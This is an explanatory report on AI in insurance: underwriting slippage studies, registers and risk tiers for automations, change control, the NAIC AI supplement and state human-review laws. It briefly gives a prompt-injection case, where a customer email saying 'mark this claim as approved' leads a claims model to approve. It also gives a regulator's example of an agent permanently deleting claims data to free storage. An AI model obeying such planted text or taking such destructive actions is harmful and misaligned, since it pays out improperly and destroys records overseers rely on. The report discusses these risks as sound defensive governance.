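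The first accelerated underwriting programmes appeared in 2012, though most date from 2017 or 2018. According to Celent, a survey by the reinsurer Gen Re found that 82% of US life insurers had adopted the practice. The published studies don't separate programmes that use AI from those that use fixed rules, but they are still the best evidence on what happens when an insurer stops collecting information that a human underwriter would have used.

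Even after more than a decade of accelerated underwriting, insurers can learn little from actual deaths because most of the policies are recent and the customers tend to be young and healthy. Hu and Kocisak (2026) note in *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, written for the reinsurer RGA, that credible claims experience is still emerging. Insurers therefore estimate mortality slippage, which is how much expected deaths increase, compared with full underwriting, when insurers accept people they would otherwise have declined or put people in the wrong risk class.

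Suppose 3% of approved applicants have three times the expected mortality, and the other 97% have exactly the expected mortality. The group's mortality is

0.97 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.06

or 6% above plan. An insurer that expected 1,000 deaths should expect 1,060.

Smaller errors matter much less. If 10% of the applicants had 1.2 times the expected mortality, the total would be 0.90 + 0.10 × 1.2 = 1.02, or 2% above plan. *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates* (Hu and Pickett, 2026) describes people whom traditional underwriting would have declined as typically the largest source of slippage.

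Some slippage may be worth accepting. In an example from Hu and Kocisak, a 35-year-old man buys $250,000 of cover for 20 years and gets too good a class, which costs the insurer $69 in today's money. *EHR Retro Study*, a Munich Re analysis by Innes and Dalton, puts the average cost of laboratory tests and a doctor's statement at $175. On those figures, testing this man would cost more than misclassifying him. The same mistake would cost far more for an older customer with a larger policy, so average slippage can be low even when some errors are expensive.

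### Random holdouts and post-issue audits

Insurers estimate slippage by giving some applicants the scrutiny that the programme normally skips. One method is the random holdout, in which a randomly chosen share of cases still gets full human handling:

1. The accelerated programme approves an application and assigns a risk class.
2. Before making a final offer, the insurer randomly selects some of these applicants and asks them to take the medical exam and tests after all.
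3. An underwriter assigns a class, or declines the applicant, using the full evidence.
4. The insurer gives each class a relative mortality, such as 1 for a standard non-smoker and 1.5 for someone in moderately worse health.
5. It adds up these numbers using the underwriter's classes, then again using the programme's classes, and divides the first total by the second. A result of 1.10 means 10% slippage.

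In a post-issue audit, the insurer randomly selects policies that have already begun and orders each customer's health records or a doctor's statement. An experienced underwriter assesses each case as if it were a new application, and the insurer compares the resulting risk class with the original one. The customer avoids an exam but can face worse consequences. Munich Re's *Accelerated Underwriting* says the insurer may rescind the policy (cancel it from the start) if she misrepresented something important.

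Insurers also audit cases that look suspicious, such as sales by an agent with a poor record. These audits find more problems per case, but they can't show how common problems are across the whole programme.

Seeman and Herzog pooled random holdouts and audits covering more than 33,000 people who applied to 30 US programmes from 2013 to 2023. Samples ranged from 74 cases to over 5,000. Overall, 81% of people stayed in the same class. The table also uses figures from Munich Re's follow-up on the same data.

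| | Random holdouts | Post-issue audits |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 16 | 18 |
| Cases left in the same class | 77% | 86% |
| Estimated mortality slippage | 12% | 15% |
| Errors each finds more often | Undisclosed smoking, small differences, classes that were too strict | Undisclosed illness or drug use, people the insurer should have declined |

The audits agreed with the original decision more often than the random holdouts did, but found more slippage because the errors they found were more serious. A doctor's file may contain a diagnosis that a blood test misses, but the doctor may not know that the patient smokes. Seeman and Herzog recommend using both audits and random holdouts, as does an industry panellist quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *LIMRA panelists suggest best practices for accelerated underwriting*, who calls random holdouts the "gold standard".

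Testing holdouts can underestimate slippage, because people with something to hide can withdraw when the insurer asks for a blood test. In a 2022 Munich Re survey, an average of 10% of holdouts withdrew. Suppose an insurer holds out 1,000 applicants from the earlier example, of whom 30 have three times the expected mortality. If 100 withdraw, including 15 of those 30, the insurer tests 900 people and finds 15 serious cases. It estimates slippage of 3.3%, when the true figure for its approved applicants is 6%.

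Small audit samples can also mislead. In an example from the Society of Actuaries' *Confusing the Matrix*, an audit of 300 cases could not rule out an assumed slippage of 8%, but an audit of 3,000 could.

Slippage has risen over the 11 years of Munich Re's data. Part of the increase comes from new programmes joining, but among programmes with several consecutive years of results, more got worse than got better. Seeman and Herzog suggest that less honest applicants may be offsetting improvements in the programmes. An average of 12% or 15% is also a poor guide to any one firm. *Assessing Mortality Impact of Digital Underwriting Evidence* (Hu, Pickett and Waas, 2025) compared two insurers and found that slippage from basic data alone was much higher at one than at the other.

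### What the slippage studies have to assume

All these estimates use the full underwriting decision as a proxy for how long people actually live. This is reasonable for ordinary classes, where insurers have decades of claims data, but much less so for people the insurer newly declines.

RGA's *The Danger of Keeping It Too Simple with Digital Underwriting Evidence* describes 156 applicants whom an accelerated process had accepted. Underwriters declined 13 of them after seeing their electronic health records. Whether that was an improvement depends on how long those 13 people live, which the insurer won't learn because it won't have policies on them.

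If the 13 have five times the normal mortality and the other 143 have normal mortality, the original group's mortality was (143 + 13 × 5) ÷ 156 = 1.33 times the normal rate. Declining the 13 reduces it by 25%. If the 13 also have normal mortality, declining them does not reduce mortality, and 13 people lose their life cover needlessly. Hu and Pickett recognise this and explain that RGA's earlier studies gave a range based on a cautious and a generous assumption.

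Innes and Dalton simulated decisions on 144 applications and found that starting with health records improved expected mortality by 25%. Among the 92 cases that both methods could decide, the records led to a stricter decision in 12%, or about 11 people. The study assumes that the stricter decisions were right. Munich Re is a strategic partner of MIB, which supplies such records, so it has an interest in the result.

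### Whether AI should decide or only inform

Many people in the industry think underwriters should still make the decisions. Justin Camara, who runs the US business of the insurer CFC, says AI should inform underwriting decisions but not make them (Sellers, 2026, *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them*). The American Academy of Actuaries' *AI Use Cases in Insurance and Pension* (2026) calls human review critical for complex, high-stakes decisions.

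The benchmark results support this view for unusual cases, since models did worst when an insurer's rules produced surprising answers. Mortality slippage is weaker support than it appears, because much of it comes from the missing medical tests. A human underwriter who saw only the application form would also miss many of the smokers.

In the longer term, automation may erode underwriters' skills. *Inside the Study* (Mohammed, Rengachary and Chittal, 2026) analysed more than 400 responses from underwriters at a conference. Many worried that automation would take over the routine cases on which new underwriters learn, leaving nobody able to challenge the model. This is plausible, but it is a prediction by people whose own jobs are changing, and the study did not measure any loss of skill.

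The main objection to relying on human review is that underwriters disagree with one another far more than their managers realise, so the premium depends heavily on who handles the application. In 2015 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the same cases to 48 underwriters at a large insurer, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, and among the insurer's claims adjusters it was 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. If one underwriter charges $9,500 and another $16,700, for example, the gap is 55% of the average of the two prices.

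This result comes from one company, and it measures disagreement rather than accuracy. An automation could price every applicant consistently and still get the prices wrong. Repeated runs by Dsouza and colleagues showed that agents built on generative models aren't fully consistent either.

MassMutual, a US life insurer that uses a predictive model to score applicants' mortality risk, provides better evidence for letting a model decide. *Transforming Underwriting in the Life Insurance Industry* reports that the score outperformed traditional underwriting by 6% when measured by claims. A later paper, *Improving the Accuracy and Transparency of Underwriting with AI*, reports 9% fewer claims in the healthiest group. These are the company's own results, and the model was built on one of the industry's largest sets of applications. They provide little evidence about whether a generative model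 can safely decide from a broker's email.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that differences between decision-makers can help recover information missing from selectively labeled data. Suppose the invented insurer randomly assigns 1,000 home applications to a strict underwriter and 1,000 to a lenient one. The strict underwriter accepts 800 applicants, whose claims total $400,000. The lenient one accepts 900, whose claims total $455,000. If the lenient underwriter accepts everyone the strict one would, plus another 100, those extra customers cost about $550 each. At a premium of $700, the strict underwriter has probably been turning away profitable customers. An insurer that replaces both underwriters with one automation loses this comparison, unless it deliberately accepts a few of the applicants the automation would decline.

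## Registering every automation, ranking it by risk and controlling changes

The hypothetical insurer can't check an automation for wrong refusals or mispriced policies if it doesn't know the automation exists, so it needs a register, a list of every AI automation in the firm. It then gives each automation a risk tier, which determines who may release it and who may change it.

### Finding the automations

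No single search will find every automation. The low-code platform can export a list of the automations on it, with each builder's account and the date of the last run, but the list omits anything staff made with other tools. Invoices from AI suppliers and network traffic records show which other departments send text to a model. The insurer also lists every way it can pay money, change a customer's record or send a letter, and traces each one back to whatever triggers it. This search is the slowest but probably the most useful, because most automations that could harm a customer use one of those routes.

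The insurer should also ask its staff which automations they use. In Microsoft's survey, 29% of employees had used unsanctioned agents, which suggests that there are many to find. But people won't admit to an unsanctioned automation if they expect an order to switch it off. The insurer could offer a three-month amnesty, during which anyone can register an automation and keep running it while somebody assesses it, unless it puts customers at risk.

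Comparing two searches gives a rough idea of how many automations both of them missed. Suppose the platform export finds 240 automations, the staff survey finds 200, and 160 appear on both lists. The survey therefore found two-thirds of the automations in the export. If it also found two-thirds of all the automations in the firm, the total is

240 × 200 ÷ 160 = 300

The two lists together contain 280 of an estimated 300 automations, so about 20 are still missing. This estimate is probably too low, because someone who avoids the approved platform is also less likely to answer the survey. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations.

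The insurer also has to decide what counts as one automation. The burst-hose claim passed through two AI models in a single workflow, and one model may serve 30 different workflows. The US state insurance regulators' association (NAIC) ran into the same confusion with the questionnaire it is developing on insurers' use of AI. Its September draft had to clarify which questions concern whole AI systems and which concern individual models, according to the list of changes in NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*. The simplest solution is to give each workflow one entry and link it to a separate list of models, so that when a model fails, the insurer can look up every automation that uses it.

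### A completed entry

This is the invented insurer's entry for the automation that decides household claims.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner and deputy | D. Whitlock, head of household claims; P. Nair |
| Purpose | Pay or refuse household claims of up to $5,000 |
| Outside its purpose | Cancelling policies, answering complaints |
| Decisions affected | 32,000 payments and 8,000 refusals a year |
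| Data | Claim emails, photographs, invoices, policy records, past claims |
| Permissions | Read policies, write to claim files, order payments of up to $5,000, send letters |
| Account | Its own, with no link to any employee's login |
| Models | Generative model, March 2026 version; fraud model, version 7 |
| Instructions | Version 31, September 14, 2026 |
| Upstream | Claims mailbox sorter |
| Downstream | Payment run, customer letters, training data for the next fraud model |
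| Risk tier | High |
| Last full test | September 14, 2026, on 500 cases |
| Next review | December 2026 |

An insurer that wrote its register only to satisfy an examiner could leave out several of these rows. The draft in NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* lists seven things a model inventory should cover: the model's name, how the insurer uses it, the wider use case, the business area, the level of risk, and the effects on consumers and on the insurer's finances. The list omits the owner, permissions and downstream automations. When something breaks, the insurer needs all three to know whom to call, what the automation could have done and where its output went.

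Permissions deserve particular attention because agents can increasingly act on other systems. According to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators in August 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England had reviewed more than 177,000 tools for AI agents. Over 16 months, tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65%. The number of servers that let agents make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in one year. These figures cover tools from many developers and don't measure how many insurers use them.

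A register maintained by hand quickly goes out of date. The insurer can compare the platform's export with the register every night and send the differences to the builder's manager. A person still has to enter changes of owner and purpose.

### What goes wrong in low-code estates

Firms have had similar trouble with spreadsheets. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. The bank's report on the loss, published in January 2013, described a new risk model that ran on a series of spreadsheets, with staff copying data between them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates when its designer had meant to divide by their average, which made the risk look smaller. The error was only one of several causes, but the bank was relying on a homemade tool whose controls were far too weak for such an important decision. By then many US companies already kept lists of their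 important spreadsheets, restricted who could edit them and logged changes, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers to assess their controls over financial reporting.

Software robots, which copy a clerk's clicks and typing, came next. They needed logins, and they often stopped when somebody moved a button on the screen, which was inconvenient but easy to notice. A generative model that receives an unfamiliar form may instead continue and produce a plausible answer, so people may not notice the problem.

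The most common problem with automations that staff build on low-code platforms is probably that their owners leave or change jobs. Suppose 12% of the insurer's owners leave each year and another 10% change jobs internally. If each owner has one automation, 66 of the 300 lose their owner every year, more than one a week. Some stop working when the IT department closes the builder's account. The others keep running, but nobody understands the reasons for some of their instructions, such as an exception for caravans. Naming a deputy for each automation in the register helps, provided the personnel system alerts the deputy before the owner leaves.

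An automation may also run with its builder's access rights. Suppose a claims supervisor who can approve payments of $10,000 builds an automation to label incoming emails, and it connects to the claims system through her login. It only needs to read and label emails, but it can also approve payments. A colleague who can edit the automation can use it to approve payments too, and the payment log will show the supervisor's name. Customers' emails add another risk, because a generative model processes them together with its instructions and may not distinguish between the two. If an email contains "mark this claim as approved", the model might approve the claim. The automation would do little damage if it could only label emails.

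Editing a live automation is risky because the change is tested on real customers. In the earlier example of gradual leaks, one bad instruction caused 1,200 wrong refusals a year. If somebody had added that instruction on a Friday afternoon, the automation would have wrongly refused about ten customers by Monday afternoon and about 100 within a month. If the platform kept no earlier version, the insurer would also struggle to find out what the instructions said before the edit.

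Chains of automations can fail even when each builder has been careful. Suppose a handler builds an automation that summarises long email threads for colleagues. The summaries are only a convenience, so the automation sits in the low tier. A year later, another team connects the household claims automation to the summaries because they are shorter and cheaper to process than the emails. One summary omits that a hose burst overnight, and the claims automation refuses the claim as a gradual leak. Neither team designed the two automations to work together, and the summariser is still in the low tier although its output now affects whether claims are refused.

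Imsirovic described a similar pattern to regulators, calling it "fragile tool layering". A pilot works, more people start using the tool, and the company realises only later that the surrounding process never caught up. He thought companies got into this situation gradually rather than by choice.

Small errors also accumulate in long chains. If five steps each handle 98% of cases correctly, and errors are independent and never corrected by a later step, only about 90% of cases get through without an error (0.98⁵).

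### Assigning risk tiers

Microsoft's guidance for its low-code tools sorts agents into three zones, mainly by who builds them and how widely they are shared. One zone is for agents that employees make for themselves, another is for agents that teams share, and the third is for agents that professional developers run for the whole organisation. The controls become stricter as more people use an agent. One advantage is that software can enforce much of this scheme, because the platform already records who built each agent and who can open it.

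Imsirovic proposed judging the use of an AI system by five considerations instead, which Mondaq (2026) summarises as follows:

1. The importance of the decision that the system influences.
2. The degree of autonomy, meaning how much it can do without a person.
3. Whether the insurer can reconstruct and explain its outputs or actions.
4. How quickly its behaviour can change, either gradually or through a supplier's update.
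5. How far the insurer depends on third parties, including whether it can test, challenge and override the system.

The presentation was for discussion, and was neither NAIC policy nor part of AM Best's rating criteria. Imsirovic gave no formula for combining the five. An insurer could add up a score for each, but a low score for autonomy could then offset a high score for the importance of the decision.

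The invented insurer uses a different rule. An automation starts in the high tier if its output can affect a customer's money or cover without a person's involvement, in the medium tier if a person uses its output to make a decision about a customer's money or cover, and in the low tier otherwise. It moves up one tier if at least two of the other three considerations (reconstruction, speed of change and dependence on third parties) are a serious concern. The table applies this rule to three automations.

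| | Household claims automation | Refusal drafter | IT request sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | IT department | A claims supervisor | IT department |
| Users | Whole claims department | Only the supervisor | All employees |
| Importance | Pays and refuses claims | Drafts refusal letters that she checks and sends | Sends requests to the right IT team |
| Autonomy | High | Low | High |
| Reconstruction | Good, since it stores inputs and outputs | Poor, since it keeps no drafts | Good |
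| Speed of change | Slow, with a fixed model version | Fast, with automatic model updates | Slow, with a fixed model version |
| Dependence | Outside model, but the insurer can test it | Outside model, with no tests | Outside model, but easy to replace |
| Microsoft's zones | Strictest | Lightest | Strictest |
| The insurer's rule | High | High | Low |

Microsoft's zones put the IT request sorter under the strictest controls, which wastes some effort because a mistake only delays a password reset. The refusal drafter is more worrying. It gets the lightest controls because only the supervisor uses it, but a bad draft could persuade her to refuse a valid claim.

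The insurer can use both schemes. Zones work well as automatic limits on what people can build. For example, if the insurer blocks personal automations from reading claim files, the supervisor can't build the drafter without asking for approval. The five considerations are better for deciding how much scrutiny an automation needs.

The type of AI alone is a poor guide to how much governance an automation needs. Imsirovic told the regulators that an agent processing narrowly defined policy changes may need less governance than a similar agent paying claims. He also ranked tools that extract medical records or summarise claims above a simple research assistant, even when all of them only help a person, because the output of the first group matters more. Reviewers of that output need enough information, time and authority to question it.

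The five don't cover whether the insurer can undo the harm. At the same meeting, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada's insurance regulator compared a chatbot that gives a customer wrong information, which somebody can correct later, with an agent that permanently deletes the company's claims data to free up storage. A storage clean-up automation makes no decisions about customers, so it would start in the low tier under the invented insurer's rule. The insurer should therefore put any automation that can permanently destroy records in the high tier until somebody removes that permission.

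When automations are chained, each should take the highest tier of any automation that relies on its output, unless something reliable checks that output first. Under this rule, the email summariser would have moved to the high tier as soon as the claims team connected it. Applying the rule strictly could put every mailbox sorter in the high tier, but the claims mailbox sorter could stay in the medium tier if a person looked at every email it could not label with confidence and the claims automation rejected anything that was not a claim.

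Owners have a reason to choose a low tier, since it means less work for them. Someone outside the owner's department should confirm the tier and occasionally recheck earlier ratings. If 12 of the 240 low-tier automations belong in a higher tier, a random check of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one.

Examiners want the insurer's rating of inherent risk, meaning the risk before controls. The insurer's rule doesn't give this for the refusal drafter, because it already counts the supervisor's check, which is a control, in the drafter's favour. An examiner could reasonably start the drafter in the high tier. If the supervisor began saving every draft and kept the model version fixed, the insurer's rule would put the drafter in the medium tier, so the register should record both the inherent rating and the current tier.

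### Controlling releases and changes

The builder of a high-tier automation should work on a copy and be unable to edit the live version. When a change is ready, a different person reviews it, runs the tests and releases it. The reviewer must also be free to reject the change, so the review adds little protection if the builder is the reviewer's manager.

Each automation should have its own account with the least access it needs. For household claims, that includes ordering a payment but not changing the customer's bank details. Imsirovic suggested making the level of approval depend on the action, since looking something up is very different from changing cover or issuing a payment. A daily spending limit is another safeguard. The insurer makes 32,000 payments a year, about 88 a day. If the average payment is $900, it pays about $79,000 a day, so a $150,000 limit would allow for a busy day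 while capping the daily loss from a serious fault. Somebody would have to raise the limit after a storm.

The insurer also needs a fixed set of test cases with known correct answers, which it reruns at every change. For household claims, it could build one like this:

1. Randomly select 500 past claims, so that the set resembles ordinary work.
2. Have two experienced handlers decide each claim separately, without seeing the automation's answer. A third settles disagreements.
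3. Add rare but important cases, such as unreadable photographs, forged invoices, amounts just under a limit and emails that contain instructions to the model.
4. After every fault, add a case that would have exposed it.
5. Keep some of the cases from the builder, who might otherwise adjust the instructions until they work on the test and nowhere else.

The approver compares the old and new versions case by case, because overall accuracy can hide a serious change. Suppose somebody adds the faulty instruction about gradual leaks, which affects 3% of claims. In a set of 500 claims, about 15 would switch from payment to refusal, all for the same reason. If the new version also corrected 15 old mistakes, overall accuracy would stay the same, but the approver would still see the 15 new refusals.

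A small test set is much less likely to reveal the fault. A random set of 100 claims would contain about three affected ones on average, with a 5% chance of containing none (0.97¹⁰⁰). Even a random set of 500 has a 61% chance of missing a fault that affects one claim in 1,000 (0.999⁵⁰⁰), so the insurer has to choose some rare cases deliberately.

Dsouza and colleagues found that generative models are inconsistent from run to run, so the approver should run each important case several times and pass it only if every answer is right. The test set also needs new cases as policy wordings and repair costs change, but the old ones should stay so that the insurer can compare results over time.

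Suppliers often let customers either use a specific dated version of a model or always use the newest one. Choosing the dated version, called pinning, keeps the model from changing before the insurer has tested its replacement. Pinning only postpones the problem, since suppliers eventually retire old versions, and vendors' changes can also alter decisions in other ways. Contracts can give the insurer testing rights and notice of important updates, though Imsirovic warned that these can be hard to obtain. The NAIC is separately drafting a framework that would include notifications of material changes to outside data and models. Mondaq reports that regulators narrowed the framework's first phase to property and casualty pricing and underwriting, so it wouldn't yet help with claims.

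A pinned model can still behave very differently if something around it changes. Imsirovic cited UK AI Security Institute tests on simulated multi-step cyberattacks, in which raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved performance by 59% without retraining. An insurer may therefore need to reapprove an agent after giving it more attempts, better tools or wider access.

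The approval should cover the whole automation, and the insurer should decide in advance which changes require a new approval. The table lists these changes for the invented insurer's high tier.

| Change | Steps before the change goes live |
|---|---|
| Edit to instructions, a rule or a threshold | Run all test cases; get approval from someone other than the editor |
| New model or model version | Run all test cases several times; get approval |
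| New data source or document type | Add test cases for it; run the full set; get approval |
| New permission, tool or larger computing budget | Reassess the tier; test the limits; get approval |
| Another automation starts using the output | Reassess both tiers; test the whole chain |
| New product, policy wording or customer group | Add test cases; run the full set; get approval |
| Expected volume rises by half | Reassess the tier and the spending limit |

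The email summariser's change from helping colleagues to feeding a claims decision would have triggered a reassessment, although nobody had edited the summariser. A change of owner only needs a new entry in the register and a handover, because it doesn't alter the automation.

### Central approval or self-service

A central team can apply the same standards everywhere and see chains of automations that individual departments can't, but it can also become a bottleneck. If each of the insurer's 300 automations changes once a month and each approval takes two hours, the team needs 600 hours a month, or four full-time staff. Most of that time would go to low-tier automations. A handler who waits three weeks for approval to reword an email label may build the next automation somewhere the team can't see.

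With self-service in the low tier, only 60 changes a month need central approval. The team could spend two hours on each of the 45 medium-tier changes and ten on each of the 15 high-tier changes, and still need only 240 hours a month.

Self-service would still need limits, and the platform should enforce them because a busy handler may forget a written policy. It could block low-tier automations from accessing payments, claim decisions or customer letters. It could also stop them from sending output to another automation unless their owners register the connection. Low-tier automations could expire after a year unless the owner renews them, which would remove many whose builders have left.

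The main danger of self-service is that builders may assign the wrong risk tier. A builder may think a tool is harmless but be wrong about where its output goes. Technical limits reduce that danger but don't remove it, since someone can still copy a bad summary into a claim file by hand. Even so, requiring central approval for every small edit would probably lead to more unregistered automations.

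When the chair of the NAIC working group asked where companies struggle most, Imsirovic said that too many use AI tools without redesigning their workflows around them. He also said that insurers mostly tell him about their AI governance in conversation, and that he hasn't seen much documentation. His evidence comes from talking to companies, and AM Best doesn't formally collect data on the subject. But if he is right, many insurers would find it hard to prove that their controls work.

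### The NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement

State insurance examiners are developing a standard way to ask for that proof. The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, originally the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, is a set of optional questionnaires for examining how insurers use AI. It supplements the NAIC's examination handbooks, which still govern how examiners choose companies and test the companies' statements.

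The Supplement has four parts, or exhibits:

- Exhibit A counts an insurer's AI systems and models by business area, such as claims or underwriting, and separates models that directly affect consumers from those with a material financial effect.
- Exhibit B covers the insurer's AI governance programme, including the board's role, testing and oversight of suppliers.
- Exhibit C covers individual high-risk models, including their version, limitations, testing and any past regulatory action.
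- Exhibit D covers the data that models use, from weather and aerial images to medical records and social media.

An examiner can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI or uses it only for low-risk work. This saves effort but relies heavily on the insurer's judgement. In the September draft (version 5.0), the insurer sets the criteria for high-risk models, so an insurer that puts too many automations in the low tier could also keep them out of Exhibit C. Examiners can ask for the insurer's risk assessment and model inventory, and might notice the misclassification there.

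Separating consumer effects from financial ones is useful because a serious problem for customers can be small for an insurer. The invented insurer's wrong refusals cost $1.2 million a year. A large company might consider that immaterial to its accounts, but 400 customers still lost money they were owed.

The industry objected to the process before the pilot began. In a joint letter, *NAIC Big Data and AI (H) Working Group's AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, eight trade associations (ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, BCBSA, CAI, IRI, NAMIC and RAA) asked regulators to publish version 3.0 of the tool for comment before any state started. Trade groups also wanted the pilot to be voluntary, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. NAIC (2026) planned an updated draft and public sessions in February, then a pilot from March to September. Under the plan, participating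 states could still take other regulatory action on AI during the pilot.

Twelve states took part: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used the questions in examinations already planned, and others sent them as a standalone questionnaire. The state regulators met nearly every week, and NAIC surveyed the companies about their experience. The August minutes describe how the states used the Supplement but not what they found at any insurer, so the minutes don't show whether the questions identify faulty automations.

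NAIC revised the draft three times that autumn. Trade associations, suppliers and AI governance consultants sent more than 20 comment letters on version 6.0, according to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026). Version 7.0 made several changes the industry wanted. It limited Exhibit D to data in high-risk models, removed a question about testing for proxy relationships (where one piece of data stands in for another), and dropped a standalone question about agents from Exhibit C.

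Other changes closely match controls an insurer would want anyway. Examiners can ask whether the people who validate a model are independent of its developers, and which material changes trigger approval, revalidation or closer monitoring. They can also ask how the insurer learns of changes to outside models and whether its human reviewers have real authority. The exhibits pair questions with requests for documents, so a completed register and a dated test result would be more useful than a description of what the insurer intends to do.

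Version 7.0 also lets examiners exclude simpler predictive models and fixed rules from the Supplement entirely, on the grounds that rate filings, in which insurers explain their prices to regulators, already provide enough oversight. That reasoning works for many pricing formulas but is weak for claims decisions. Cigna's PxDx followed fixed rules, and a rate filing would not show whether doctors were opening patients' files before denying claims. Examiners could still choose to ask about a system like PxDx.

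Regulators rejected some of the industry's other requests and kept questions about how insurers discover unsanctioned AI, govern general-purpose assistants and decide when an assistant becomes high-risk. Industry groups feared that the questions would cover ordinary productivity tools. Answering them could take a lot of work, but insurers can't know whether unsanctioned AI is harmless unless they look for it.

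The industry also wanted "Adverse Consumer Impact" to cover only effects that break regulatory standards. Legal 500 explains that the wider wording could include lawful premium increases and decisions not to renew a policy. But an examiner often has to look at a decision before knowing whether it was lawful.

The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at NAIC's meeting in Dallas on November 14 to 17, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026). Its adoption there is unconfirmed. Legal 500's article, dated November 18, still describes the vote as a plan.

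Insurers have good reason to prepare either way, because examiners can already ask about AI under their existing powers. The Supplement doesn't create new requirements for insurers' AI programmes. State bank supervisors are moving in the same direction. Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that their national organisation released an examination framework in September, which includes a guide to identifying high-risk uses and separate guidance on agents and outside suppliers. Its practical advice to financial firms also starts with finding out where they use AI.

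## Deciding which decisions a person must make

The invented insurer's register shows what each automation can do, but the insurer still has to decide which cases need human review. It must start with the reviews the law requires, which a firm can't skip just because they cost too much. Where the law leaves the choice open, the insurer can compare the cost of reviewing cases with the cost of the errors that reviewers would catch.

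### US state laws on refusing health care

California's SB 1120, in force since January 1, 2025, bars software from refusing, delaying or changing a patient's care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that, according to the California Department of Insurance's guidance on the law, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025). The software must also take account of the patient's own medical history, so an insurer couldn't stop paying for a nursing facility on day 20 just because the median patient goes home by then.

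Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on AI in health insurance decisions in 2025, according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026). More states passed laws in 2026. The table draws on two summaries of the 2026 laws, National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) and RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), and adds Arizona's 2025 law, which had a delayed start.

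| State | Start date | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | June 11, 2026 | A clinician considers the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her circumstances before refusing |
| Arizona | July 1, 2026 | A medical director reviews each refusal individually and uses independent judgment |
| Indiana | July 1, 2026 | A health professional reviews the case before the insurer pays a claim at a cheaper billing code |
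| Iowa | July 1, 2026 | AI may do the first review, but can't be the only basis for a refusal, delay or downgrade |
| Alabama | October 1, 2026 | The insurer considers the patient's own history and certifies each year that it monitors the AI's accuracy |
| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | A qualified professional reviews a refusal before it goes out |
| Georgia | January 1, 2027 | A clinical peer takes part in the review, and AI can't override the peer's judgment |
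| Utah | January 1, 2027 | The reviewer uses independent medical judgment |
| Illinois | January 1, 2028 | A person reviews every decision to pay at a cheaper billing code |

The laws differ most in how much work they require from the reviewer. In Arizona the medical director may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. Mondaq reports that an Oklahoma bill, still pending in July, would require a qualified person to review each decision but let them rely on the AI's output. A doctor signing refusals in batches, as at Cigna, could come close to satisfying the Oklahoma bill. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* that most state legislation he had seen would require a human to sign off on the AI's proposals, and that it was unclear how much effect the laws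 would have.

Maryland has added a check that doesn't depend on the reviewer's diligence. Health insurers there must report their adverse decisions every quarter and disclose whether they used AI or other software (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). The insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase.

These laws all leave large gaps. Almost all concern medical necessity, so they may not apply when an insurer refuses a claim because the policy excludes the treatment, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). They also generally don't apply to plans in which the employer pays workers' medical claims itself, and most Americans with insurance from an employer are in such plans. Federal law requires these plans to give every claim a "full and fair" review, but regulators haven't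 explained what that means for AI. In one case KFF describes, the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically refusing claims in bulk. The administrator agreed to a settlement that created a fund for patients whose claims it had improperly refused.

### US laws that could reach a home insurer

Florida nearly required a person to decide refusals in other types of insurance. The bill, described in the Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, would have stopped insurers, including workers' compensation carriers, from refusing or reducing a claim solely because of an AI system's output. The House passed it on March 5, 2026, but it died in a Senate committee eight days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*.

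The Colorado General Assembly did pass a broader law, *Senate Bill 26-189*. It lets a customer ask for human review after an adverse decision that software materially influenced, even if a person made the final decision. The firm must provide the review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law covers underwriting, pricing and claims in all types of insurance, but it exempts fraud prevention, so it's unclear whether a customer could challenge a refusal that began with a fraud score.

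The same law has a useful definition of meaningful human review. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained for the job, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output.

Insurance customers may gain little from this right. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, explain that the law treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithmic discrimination. A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could also delay the start date of January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

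Most states still let home insurers choose whether a person reviews a refusal. The decision must comply with ordinary insurance law, including rules on unfair trade practices and discrimination. According to KFF, by April 2026 at least 25 states had issued guidance based on the NAIC's model bulletin on AI, which covers all types of state-regulated insurance.

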